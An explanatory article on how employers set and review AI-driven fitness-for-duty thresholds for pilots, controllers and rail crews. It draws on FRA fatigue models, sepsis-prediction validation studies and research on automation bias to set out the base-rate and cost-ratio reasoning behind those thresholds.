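# Who checks the people who review AI-set safety thresholds for critical staff

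## What AI-set thresholds decide about staff in critical roles

Fitness-for-duty monitoring measures, before or during work, whether a person can do a job safely. Employers use it for critical roles, in which one impaired person can seriously harm others, such as pilots, air traffic controllers, reactor operators, and train and lorry drivers. It usually targets fatigue, though illness, alcohol and drugs can also impair someone. An automated system gives each person a score. When the score crosses a threshold, the system issues a flag, a report that the person may be unfit to work. A flag can lead to a stand-down, which takes the person off duty for a shift or longer. A rule or a vendor sometimes fixes the threshold, but an AI-set threshold is one that the system chooses or adjusts from data.

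*Proposal for the Development of Worldwide SARPs Aimed at Integrating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a working paper that Morocco submitted to ICAO, the UN's civil aviation body, describes fatigue management for air traffic controllers as still relying mainly on the older methods of limiting duty hours and having staff declare themselves unfit. Self-declaration can fail because staff don't report their fatigue or don't recognize how severe it is. In a survey of 7,200 pilots for a European pilots' association, covered in The Brussels Times' *Three-quarters of European pilots report cockpit microsleeps, survey finds*, 76% said they had briefly fallen asleep on duty in the previous month, and only one in three said they routinely reported being too tired to fly. Cheng (2025), in *Fatigue is still a safety risk for air travel*, cites research in which people rated themselves only moderately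 sleepy after their performance had dropped significantly.

### From a test to a stand-down

*Use of the psychomotor vigilance test to aid in the selection of risk controls* (Mollicone, Kan and colleagues, 2023) describes nearly every step from test to consequence at PHI Health, an American air ambulance operator that tested its crews' reaction times between January 2019 and August 2020. Near the start and end of each duty, and after night transports, crew members took the psychomotor vigilance test (PVT), the standard reaction-time measure in sleep research. For three minutes, they tapped a tablet screen whenever a number appeared, which happened at random moments. The software counted every response slower than 355 milliseconds as a lapse and every premature tap as a false start. The score was the sum of the two, and the threshold was 12. People typically score 8 to 11 after more than 16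 hours awake, or with a blood alcohol level of 0.04 grams per decilitre, so someone in either state would usually pass.

Of 95,493 usable tests, 2.1% reached the threshold. In this first phase, a failed test had no automatic consequence, but crew members saw their own results and could take themselves off duty. PHI Health planned a second phase in which it would respond to every failure, for instance by giving the person an hour or more of protected rest before they resumed work. Mollicone and colleagues judged the disruption acceptable, at roughly 2 duty shifts in 100. They all work for PHI Health or Pulsar Informatics, which makes the test software.

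That chain includes no clinician. In the fuller arrangement, a clinical reviewer (a physician, psychologist or nurse) receives the flag and confirms or overturns it. The employer may wait for that decision before standing the person down, or may act on the flag at once and let the clinician decide when the person returns. A fast response leaves little time for a medical opinion, which pushes employers towards acting first. Damian Penney, an executive at the camera vendor Optix, writes in *It's time to wake up to fatigue management* that remote staff review footage and alert a manager to high-risk cases within three minutes, and that the manager can then take the driver off the road within minutes.

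### Three levels of people

Clinical reviewers judge single flags, while governance reviewers, the members of a committee or office, approve the system and its thresholds. Either group can fail without anyone noticing. A clinician may accept flags without enough checking, which is called automation bias, and a committee may approve a threshold based only on the vendor's assurances. Such review is nominal oversight, which exists on paper but would not catch the system's errors. A third level of reviewers, the checkers, is therefore needed to examine the work of both groups. For anyone who must set up such a review or judge whether one works, the central question is who the checkers should be, which is only partly settled by law.

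Figures from Indian airlines suggest how widely reviewers can differ on similar cases. According to Business Today's *Why fatigued Indian pilots raise aviation safety concerns*, IndiGo rejected 8,449 of the 8,721 fatigue reports that its pilots filed in 2025, or 96.9%. Air India rejected 54.5%, and Air India Express, which has the same parent company, rejected none of its 278. The pilots meet the same medical standards and the airlines answer to the same regulator. An outsider cannot tell from the rejection rates alone which airline judged well. A rate of zero could mean that careful reviewers saw only genuine cases or that they approve everything, and someone would have to re-examine the cases with other evidence to find out. The pilots filed these reports themselves and no automated system had flagged them, but reviews of staff flagged by AI present the same difficulty.

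### What current systems measure, and how well

**Reaction-time tests scored against a person's own past results** otherwise resemble the PHI Health test. NeuroUX launched one in 2026. AIN's *NeuroUX Debuts Fit-for-duty Fatigue Monitoring Tool* reports that workers take a short PVT on a phone or tablet, and supervisors get the result through a dashboard or a message. AlertMeter is a similar 60-second test of shape recognition. Predictive Safety's *The AlertMeter®*, the vendor's page, says that the supervisor gets a text or email when someone falls out of range and that company policy determines the next step. In CCJ's *What's next in driver fatigue technology*, the vendor's marketing chief describes that step as a coaching session.

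In Bulk Transporter's *NeuroUX launches ‘objective’ fatigue monitoring platform*, a NeuroUX co-founder promises an "objective, baseline-referenced read" on whether a driver is fit. Predictive Safety claims "clinically proven sensitivity" for AlertMeter in *How to choose worker alertness testing in 2026*, but the research behind AlertMeter is more limited than that phrase suggests. For *Validation of AlertMeter® Fatigue Assessment Device for Transportation Workers*, Owen and Sherry (2021) kept 17 volunteers awake for up to 36 hours and tested them every two hours. Scores worsened the longer the volunteers stayed awake and correlated moderately with the PVT. Owen and Sherry called the test valid, but Predictive Safety had sponsored the work, and they acknowledged that they did not know how the results would carry over to workplaces. The correlation also does not show how many impaired people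 a given threshold would catch.

The PHI Health data raise the same doubt about the PVT itself. Crew members who reported under four hours' sleep failed 4.52% of their tests, three times the rate of those who had slept seven to nine hours. The study treats this difference, which is in the expected direction, as support for the threshold. But crew members still passed 908 of the 951 tests they took on under four hours' sleep. Short sleep does not prove impairment, and some of those people may have been fine. Still, a test that separates groups convincingly can give an employer rather little information about the individual taking it.

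**Fatigue predictions from work and rest records.** A biomathematical model estimates alertness from when a person has worked and slept, without testing the person. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail safety regulator, published a validation of one such model, the Fatigue Audit InterDyne (FAID), against records of 732 accidents that involved human error and 1,944 that did not. A valid fatigue score should rise with the risk of human-error accidents and be unrelated to the risk of other accidents. This is better evidence than most of the field has, but it concerns risk across many workers. Researchers at Naval Medical Research Unit Dayton say that such models don't account for individual differences in susceptibility to fatigue.

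Vendors say newer products close that gap. FleetOwner's *Fatigue Science and Dot Transportation pilot predictive fatigue management* describes a trial of Fatigue Science's Readi platform at the haulier Dot Transportation. Readi uses AI and work and rest information to predict each driver's fatigue hour by hour, and safety teams and supervisors see the predictions. The article gives no accuracy figures. The FRA has accepted an older Fatigue Science scheduling tool, FAST, for passenger railways. According to eCFR's *Analysis of work schedules; submissions; FRA review and approval of submissions*, the online text of the federal rule, that acceptance covers only one dated version of FAST, so it is not an endorsement of Readi.

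**Cameras and wearables.** In-cab cameras track eye closure, gaze and head position. The driver gets an alert, and in many fleets so does a manager, sometimes after a remote reviewer has looked at the clip. Penney says that in-cab alerts can cut "behavioural risk" by as much as 80%, a vendor's figure given without a supporting study. *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025), an independent review for the British vehicle standards agency, reports that suppliers and fleet operators said performance had improved greatly in two or three years. They also said that the industry had no agreed way to test or validate systems fitted after a vehicle leaves the factory, which heavy fleets commonly use, and they did not expect suitable standards in the next few years.

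Wearables are further from routine use in control rooms. Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa (2026), in *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*, recorded heart rate, breathing and other signals from 38 working controllers and 13 trainees in a simulator, before and after their shifts or sessions. They trained five machine-learning models in one setting and tested them in the other, and every model failed in at least one direction. Their own index, which needs no training labels, did better, though its effect among working controllers was not statistically significant. The PVT did worse than the index, moving in the expected direction for only 33 to 55% of individuals, no better than chance. The samples are small, and a change over a shift is only a proxy for impairment, so the study is more a warning about moving models between settings than a judgment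 of any product.

### Who or what sets the threshold

In US passenger rail, the threshold is fixed by a regulation that anyone can look up. A work schedule breaches it if the FAST score is 70 or lower, or the FAID score is 72 or higher, for at least 20% of the time worked in a duty tour. A railroad must get the FRA's approval before using another version of either model, and the agency audits schedules every two years. The rule applies only to schedules and does not assess a driver's condition on a given day.

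People at the vendor and operator chose the 12-error threshold at PHI Health. They published their reasons, which draw on sleep-deprivation studies and use in other workplaces, and a governance reviewer could read those studies and disagree. Checking the threshold against PHI Health's results would be harder because outsiders don't have access to the data.

Many camera systems use machine learning to classify images, and training sets the boundary between a driver glancing at the gear lever and a driver nodding off. There may be no document that states it in terms a physician could assess. The boundary depends on whose faces and which lighting conditions were in the training footage, and retraining can move it without anyone deciding to.

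A personal baseline gives each worker a different threshold, which changes over time. According to Predictive Safety, AlertMeter uses ten initial tests to learn a person's normal range, then keeps a "rolling baseline" that adjusts automatically. This makes sense because people differ and improve with practice. At PHI Health, the failure rate on a person's first two tests was 10.6%, five times the overall rate. A baseline fixed after a few poor early attempts would remain too lenient.

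Predictive Safety describes the baseline adjustment as allowing for natural improvement at the test. A governance reviewer would need to find out whether the baseline also follows a slow decline, since a worker whose sleep disorder worsened over a year might then always score close to it. A worker who was already short of sleep during the first ten tests could start with a lenient baseline. There is no single number for a committee to approve, so it can only approve a procedure and then check how that procedure affects particular people. A clinical reviewer who wants to know why someone was flagged in March needs the baseline as it stood then, and nobody can reconstruct the decision unless the employer kept it.

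One product can mix these types. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) requires new vehicles to warn a driver who reaches level 8 on a nine-point sleepiness scale, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake". The law sets that level, but the manufacturer decides which steering or lane-keeping patterns correspond to it, and the system may go through a learning phase to fit the individual driver. The manufacturer also runs the validation, with as few as ten participants.

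### Sensitivity, specificity and the base rate

As an example, an invented employer runs a control room with 10,000 shifts a month, and in 200 of them the person on duty is impaired. The system scores everyone once per shift, a clinical reviewer sees each flag, and a committee approves the threshold. The example has to be invented, at least for air traffic control. Cheng wrote in December 2025 that no real-time system in place could determine whether a controller is fit for duty.

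The base rate is the share of shifts in which the person is impaired, here 200 in 10,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of impaired people the system flags. Specificity is the share of fit people it does not flag. This example assumes a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, both chosen only for illustration.

| | Impaired | Fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 (false alarms) | 650 |
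| Not flagged | 40 (misses) | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 flags are correct, about one in four, even though the system correctly clears about 95% of fit people. Fit people are so numerous that the small share wrongly flagged still outnumbers the people correctly flagged. A clinical reviewer who made no mistakes would overturn 490 flags a month.

The base rate matters as much as the system. The *Study on the Analysis, Prevention and Management of Air Traffic Controller Fatigue* (2024), done for the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), found a critical level of fatigue in 5.6% of the 1,414 duties it covered. Critical fatigue and impairment may not be the same, but with a base rate of 5.6%, the system in the example would produce 920 flags, of which 448, nearly half, would be correct.

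A real employer would not know that 200 people were impaired. To count them, it would need a reference standard, meaning evidence of impairment or fitness obtained without the system. Vendors more often publish how frequently their tests flag people. That rate alone is not enough to judge a test's accuracy, but it does limit how many impaired people the test can catch. Predictive Safety reports that 1.5% of AlertMeter tests fall out of range. At one test per shift, that rate would give the invented employer 150 flags a month for 200 impaired people, so the test would miss at least 50 even if every flag were correct.

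Moving the threshold trades misses against false alarms. All 490 false alarms go to the clinical reviewer, who has a chance to correct them, but nobody reviews the 40 misses because nobody opens a case without a flag.

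## Setting and approving a threshold

Governance reviewers approve a threshold before any clinical reviewer sees a flag, so their mistakes affect every later decision. They should take seven steps in order: define impairment, choose a reference standard, measure the system's errors on local staff, state how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, choose the threshold, record who chose it, and control later changes. A committee that begins with the vendor's suggested number has skipped the first four steps, so it has no basis for judging that number.

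### Defining impairment and finding evidence of it

The definition of impairment should describe the person's condition, such as being too tired to respond reliably to an alarm. It should also state whether the condition must be present at the start of a shift or at any point during it. If a committee instead defines impairment as a score beyond the threshold, the system's results will be correct by definition.

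The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA)'s US passenger-rail rule, *Hours of Service of Railroad Employees* (2011), defines its fatigue threshold as a level of fatigue "at which safety may be compromised", which leaves open how much compromise is too much. The FRA compared a score of 70 on FAST (0 is worst, 100 is best) with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or with 21 hours awake. It advised caution with the alcohol comparison because alcohol often impairs people more severely and in different ways. In one simulator study, people drove faster after drinking, but tiredness did not change their speed.

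The reference standard has to identify people in the defined condition without using the system. For fatigue, a committee could use an examination by a clinician who has not seen the score, a sleep record, simulator performance, or accident records. Accidents come closest to the harm the employer wants to prevent, but they are rare. Even across all US passenger railroads, the FRA found too few accidents with usable work records to run a statistical test, so it used freight accidents instead.

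Hospital software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, uses scores and a threshold much as a fitness-for-duty system does. Its measured accuracy depends on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) studied a model from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals. The definition most common in clinical research gave 5,832 cases of sepsis, while the one behind US hospital quality reports gave 2,366. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it. Across three definitions, the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 for the same model and patients.

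### Measuring errors on local staff

The first version of Epic's sepsis prediction model shows why a vendor's accuracy figures cannot replace a local test. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, 2,552 (7%) of which involved sepsis. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic's documentation and other reports involving the company gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan researchers found an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

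Michigan Medicine used a threshold score of 6, within the range Epic suggested. At that threshold, sensitivity was 33%, specificity was 83%, and only 12% of flagged hospitalizations involved sepsis. That works out to about 1,700 missed cases and 6,100 false alarms. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not meaningful to patients or health systems.

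Those figures describe a model that Epic has since replaced. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other outside tests of the first version gave AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. In one evaluation that Dutta and colleagues cite, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when the researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its alerts may have reflected what doctors already suspected.

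Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the first version at every site. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught a smaller share of its sepsis cases than Emory did, and staff could not have known this from the alerts alone.

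The 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis before the second version could score them reliably, since it gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses would lower sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. A committee should therefore ask how many staff the system fails to score, for instance because a camera can't see their eyes, and whether the vendor's sensitivity figure includes them.

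Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them locally, citing *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (2025) by Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues. They don't say whether hospitals with an AI committee do better. They also report that, by Epic's count in August 2025, more than 100 organizations still used the first version of its sepsis model.

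It also matters when the test takes place. The four health systems collected their data after switching the second version on. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, with clinicians seeing neither score, but the sites already depended on the alerts for patient care. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues ran the model silently for over five months before the hospitals considered using it. An employer can also run a silent test before its first stand-down, but may not be able to afterwards.

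In a silent trial at the invented control room, the employer would score everyone while supervisors relied on their existing safeguards. Missed cases would be hard to find because only 40 of the 9,350 unflagged shifts a month involve an impaired person, so examining 1,000 unflagged shifts at random would find about four. Even if the reference standard had identified 50 impaired people, a measured sensitivity of 80% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 69% to 91%. The employer could examine more people on shifts where impairment is more likely, such as the end of a run of nights, and correct for the uneven sampling afterwards. A small employer may have to pool results with others in the same trade, which would make the test less specific to its own workplace.

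### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Suppose the trial has given reasonable estimates for two settings of the same system. Setting A is the one in the earlier example. Setting B has a stricter threshold, so A flags everyone B flags.

| Per 10,000 shifts | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99% |
| Correct flags | 160 | 120 |
| False alarms | 490 | 98 |
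| Misses | 40 | 80 |

Setting A catches 40 more impaired people a month, and B spares 392 fit people a false alarm. To compare the two, let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm, both measured against the correct decision for that person. The total costs are:

Setting A: 40M + 490F

Setting B: 80M + 98F

A is better when its total is lower:

40M + 490F < 80M + 98F

392F < 40M

M / F > 9.8

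So A is better only if the committee judges a miss to be more than 9.8 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss counts as 20 false alarms, A's errors are equivalent to 1,290 false alarms and B's to 1,698. If a miss counts as 5, the totals are 690 for A and 498 for B.

The same reasoning gives a rule for individuals. Suppose the probability that a person is impaired is p. Flagging them has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, because the flag is a mistake if they are fit. Leaving them on duty has an expected cost of pM. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p)F is less than pM, which rearranges to:

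p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 9.8 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 1 / 10.8, or about 9.3%. Moving from B to A adds 432 flags, of which 40, also about 9.3%, are correct. About 25% of all A's flags are correct, so a committee that looks only at that overall figure would overestimate how useful the additional flags are.

A committee doesn't need to agree on an exact ratio, because each choice remains the cheapest over a wide range:

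| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Flag nobody |
| 0.8 to 9.8 | Setting B |
| 9.8 to 233 | Setting A |
| Above 233 | Flag everybody |

A member who puts the ratio at 15 and one who puts it at 100 can both approve setting A. Decision curve analysis repeats this kind of comparison over many ratios. When Dutta and colleagues applied it to the second Epic model, they found a benefit only at low threshold probabilities, where false alarms do little harm. Such a model might be worth having for a hospital that responds to an alert with a quick look at the patient, but an employer that takes people off duty after every flag would need a more accurate one.

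No model can supply the cost ratio. Accident records may show how much impairment raises the risk of an accident, and payroll records show what a replacement costs. But people with the same data can reasonably disagree about how many fit controllers an employer may send home, some losing pay and some coming under suspicion, to keep one impaired controller off duty. Staff bear most of the harm from false alarms and the public bears much of the harm from misses, so both have a better claim to a say than the vendor does.

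Methods that choose a threshold by formula also involve a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Minimizing the total number of errors treats the two as equally bad. On that measure B, with 178 errors, beats A, with 530, but is only slightly better than flagging nobody, which gives 200. Another common method, the Youden index, picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, which favours A. When 2% of shifts involve impairment, this is equivalent to treating a miss as 49 times as bad as a false alarm. A committee may accept either ratio, but it should know which one its method implies.

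Regulators sometimes put such values in writing. In its cost-benefit analysis of the passenger-rail rule, the Federal Railroad Administration (2011) valued a statistical life at $6 million. It estimated that, compared with the hours limits then in force, the rule would cost $2.1 million and bring $1.2 million in quantified benefits over 20 years, before discounting. Preventing deaths accounted for about a third of those benefits, so a different value for a life would have changed the balance. The agency argued that benefits it had not quantified, such as fewer delays, would bring the total close to the costs. It used the $6 million figure to assess the rule as a whole and set the fatigue threshold by another method.

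### How the FRA set its fatigue thresholds

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Criteria and Procedures for Validating Biomathematical Models of Human Performance and Fatigue* describes the method. It starts with the 30-day work histories of train crews before about 400 accidents that involved human error and 1,000 that did not. The 732 and 1,944 records mentioned earlier cover the individual crew members in these accidents. The model under test turns each work history into fatigue scores, which the analyst sorts into six bands. The lowest band matches a person who has had the chance to sleep at least eight hours at night, and the highest matches someone awake for 42.5 hours.

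For each band, the analyst divides the band's share of accidents by its share of working time. If 20% of accidents happen in a band that accounts for 10% of working time, the risk there is double the average. The model passes the validity test described earlier if this ratio rises reliably with fatigue for human-error accidents but not for others. To find the threshold, the analyst pools all working time at or beyond each level of fatigue. The threshold is the level at which the risk of human-error accidents is above the mean risk for other accidents and its 95% confidence interval lies entirely above the average risk.

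For FAST, the resulting threshold was 70. The risk of a human-error accident was 21% higher at or below that score, although the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) reports some extra risk at any score below 90. The procedure finds where extra risk becomes statistically clear, and the FRA treats that as the point where risk becomes unacceptable, although whether a risk is clear and whether it is acceptable are separate questions. The procedure doesn't use a cost ratio. With more accidents on record, the confidence intervals would narrow and milder fatigue might count as unacceptable, even if nobody's view of the costs had changed.

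Using freight data adds some uncertainty. The FRA argued that freight and passenger crews do very similar work and that fatigue-related types made up a similar proportion of accidents in both sectors. But its surveys found that freight crews spent 73% of their working time at FAST scores below 90, against 14% for passenger crews. A tired driver may be equally dangerous on either kind of train, so this difference doesn't invalidate the threshold, but the accident data could not confirm that the danger is equal.

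Setting a threshold was harder for FAID, on which a higher score means more fatigue. The risk of human-error accidents rose with FAID scores, but no level showed a statistically significant increase. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) therefore converted the FAST threshold to FAID's scale. Individuals' scores on the two models matched too loosely for a direct conversion, so the FRA used averages, on which a FAST score of 70 corresponds to a FAID score of about 63. The validation report set the threshold at 60, and the FRA proposed that number in its draft rule.

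Two rail industry associations then submitted schedule data. Of the schedules that fell entirely between 4 a.m. and 8 p.m., 10.6% exceeded the proposed threshold; the FRA had expected 2.5%. In the final rule, the FRA raised the threshold to 72, which cut the share to 2.11%. It justified 72 as the upper end of a 99% confidence interval for the average FAID score at a FAST score of 70, and said railroads could now concentrate on the riskier schedules.

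The FRA had a real case for the change, because FAST had found some of the same schedules acceptable. But it chose the most lenient value within its margin of error, after seeing how many schedules each value would flag. By the agency's own calibration, FAID scores between 70 and 80 indicate "extreme fatigue". Outsiders can criticize the decision because the agency published its draft, the associations' data and its reasoning, which few employers do when they change a threshold.

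Airlines can also use model thresholds to monitor their own fatigue programmes. The *Fatigue Management Guide for Airline Operators* (2015), produced by the airline, government and pilot bodies IATA, ICAO and IFALPA, includes these thresholds among its safety performance indicators.

### Vendor defaults and pressure to cut the workload

A vendor's default may be a sensible starting point, but the vendor doesn't know the employer's base rate or how many false alarms the employer considers as bad as one miss. Michigan Medicine used a threshold within Epic's suggested range and still missed two-thirds of its cases. In the invented control room, A is better than B when one miss counts as more than 9.8 false alarms. That figure would fall to about 3.4 if 5.6% of shifts involved impairment, which was the share of duties with critical fatigue in the EASA study. Two employers that both count a miss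 as five false alarms could therefore need different settings for the same system.

Pressure to cut the workload is harder to recognize as a problem. Suppose the clinical reviewers in the control room are struggling with 650 flags a month, and a manager asks the vendor to switch from A to B. Flags fall to 218, the share that are correct rises from 25% to 55%, and the reviewers overturn fewer of them. Every figure the committee routinely sees has improved, but misses, which no report includes, have doubled from 40 to 80.

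The switch would be right if the committee thought a miss was worth fewer than 9.8 false alarms. If it had already decided otherwise, it should find more reviewers or make each review quicker. A system that scores the same person repeatedly can also suppress repeat alerts. Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing further alerts for eight hours after the first would substantially reduce the number of alerts, though it would not make the remaining ones more accurate. Anyone proposing a new threshold should have to show the committee the expected changes in both misses and workload.

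### Recording the decision and controlling changes

The record should let someone who was not at the meeting repeat the committee's reasoning. It should include the definition of impairment, the reference standard, the local results with their margins of error, the cost ratio and who set it, the settings the committee rejected, any dissent, and the exact software version. A checker could learn almost nothing from an entry such as "The committee approved the vendor's recommended configuration."

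Passenger railroads already have to do some of this. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a railroad that finds no schedule in breach of the threshold must send the FRA a declaration saying so, signed by an officer. If a schedule is in breach and the railroad cannot reduce the fatigue enough, it must explain why it needs the schedule anyway. It must also consult the affected employees and their unions and try in good faith to reach agreement. If the employees or unions still disagree, they can send their own statement to the FRA, which must consider it. An employer could copy these arrangements, including the named officer's signature, without waiting for a regulator.

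The same rule treats changes to schedules and changes to models differently. A railroad may start using a revised schedule before the FRA has approved it, as long as the railroad does any required analysis and the FRA has not rejected the schedule. The railroad needs approval before it uses another version of FAST or FAID, and for an entirely new model the FRA must also publish a notice and invite comments. This lets the railroad adjust schedules to daily needs without changing how fatigue is measured.

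That arrangement suits software that changes every few years, but it would not work for a threshold that adjusts itself after every test, as a personal baseline does, because the regulator would face a new version each day. Unannounced updates also cause problems on a smaller scale. Erin Flynn-Evans, who directs NASA's fatigue laboratory, says her team cannot validate consumer wearables if the maker changes the algorithm or withholds the raw data (Francis, 2026, *Advancing Fatigue Management Through Science and Data*).

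If a threshold adjusts itself, the committee can approve limits on the changes in advance. A plan would specify what the system may adjust and by how much. For example, it could prevent any personal threshold from moving beyond a set distance from its starting point until a clinician has looked at the case. Before each larger update, the vendor would test the new version on a fixed set of past cases and show that sensitivity had not fallen below an agreed level. The labels on those cases must come from outside the system. The employer would keep every earlier version and baseline, and the plan would name someone authorized to restore them.

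The US Food and Drug Administration accepts a similar document, called a predetermined change control plan, for medical devices that use machine learning. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application. An employer can require the same kind of plan in its contract with a vendor, even if the workplace fitness test is not a medical device.

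Between updates, someone has to watch for drift. Dutta and colleagues recalculated the sepsis model's accuracy every week and found no decline over the study. The control room could easily count its flags every week, but the count alone wouldn't show why it had changed. If flags fell from 650 to 218 a month, the staff might be better rested, or the system might have adjusted itself from setting A to setting B. To find out which, the employer would have to examine a sample of unflagged people against the reference standard again.

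## Reviewing a single flagged decision

Under setting A in the invented control room, about three in four flags are false alarms, so a flag is little more than a reason for the clinical reviewer to look at someone. The reviewer should examine or speak to the person and record a judgment before seeing the system's verdict. The reviewer should then compare the two, decide, and give reasons for the decision, whether or not it agrees with the system.

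### From the examination to the written reasons

The examination gives the reviewer evidence that the system doesn't have. A clinician can ask when the person last slept, whether they are ill and what medicines they take, and may learn that a slow reaction-time result came from an injured hand. For the same reason, the medical review officer in US workplace drug testing offers to speak to the employee before confirming a positive result. A reviewer who skips this step can judge the system only by its own output. It is also the most expensive step, because a clinician must be available during night shifts, and it requires staff to disclose private medical details. Delay makes the evidence less reliable, because someone flagged at 4 a.m. and examined at noon, after a sleep, may be fit by then even if the flag was correct. The record should therefore give the times of both the flag and the examination.

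The reviewer then records whether the person seems impaired, and how likely that is, in a form that nobody can edit later. This guards against anchoring, in which seeing a number or opinion early pulls someone's own estimate towards it. But people usually reach the reviewer because the system flagged them, so the reviewer already knows the system's verdict. The employer can still hide the score, how far it was beyond the threshold, and any explanation. It can also send some unflagged staff for review, but this quickly adds a lot of work. If the control room added 65 unflagged people a month, 91% of the people in the queue would still be flagged. Reducing that share to half would double the workload.

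Comparing the reviewer's judgment with the system's helps catch what the reviewer missed, since the system may have data from many shifts that a short interview would not reveal. The comparison takes little time, but agreement can mislead. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI advice matched a pathologist's wrong estimate of how much of a sample was tumour and so reinforced the error, an effect called false confirmation. Agreement should raise a reviewer's confidence only to the extent that the reviewer and the system relied on different evidence.

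The reviewer should apply the committee's cost ratio, or the reviews will unintentionally undo it. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the rule p > F / (F + M) keeps a person off duty when the probability of impairment is above 1/21, or about 5%. The average person flagged under setting A has about a 25% probability of being impaired. To clear that person, the reviewer needs findings at least 6.5 times as common in fit people as in impaired ones (20 × 160 / 490). A brief chat in which the person seemed fine may not be strong enough evidence. The reviewer can ask for more, but the employer then needs a replacement for longer.

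If a form requires an explanation only for overturning a flag, confirming it is quicker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Requiring a reason for either decision removes the difference in effort, but it adds some writing time, and busy reviewers may paste in stock phrases. A useful reason names a finding the reviewer obtained without the system, such as that the staff member had slept three hours. Without such reasons, a checker would struggle to interpret the override rate, the share of flags that reviewers overturn.

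### Experiments with wrong automated advice

Automation bias takes two forms, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission errors. A commission error is following wrong advice despite evidence against it, such as taking a fit controller off duty because of a flag. An omission error is failing to act because the system didn't prompt it. For example, a supervisor might leave a visibly unwell operator at the desk because the screen shows no flag, or a clinician who receives a flag for fatigue might never consider alcohol as the cause.

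*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a large language model (LLM), an AI system that generates text. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Mean diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

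Those averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors did harm only in the other three, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. Participants did not have to use the advice, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% chose to consult it.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* comes closer to testing how people review a false flag. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans twice, once unaided and once with AI marks on suspected aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable when unaided, but only 23.3% with the marks. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from 30 readings, so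 the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but the pattern suggests that an employer should not give flag review to its most junior clinicians.

There is also evidence of omission errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research in which incorrect prompts from detection software made readers miss cancers they had identified correctly without it. It also describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues where humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice reduced accuracy whatever its supposed source. A colleague's note that someone "looks exhausted" could therefore bias a reviewer much as a flag does.

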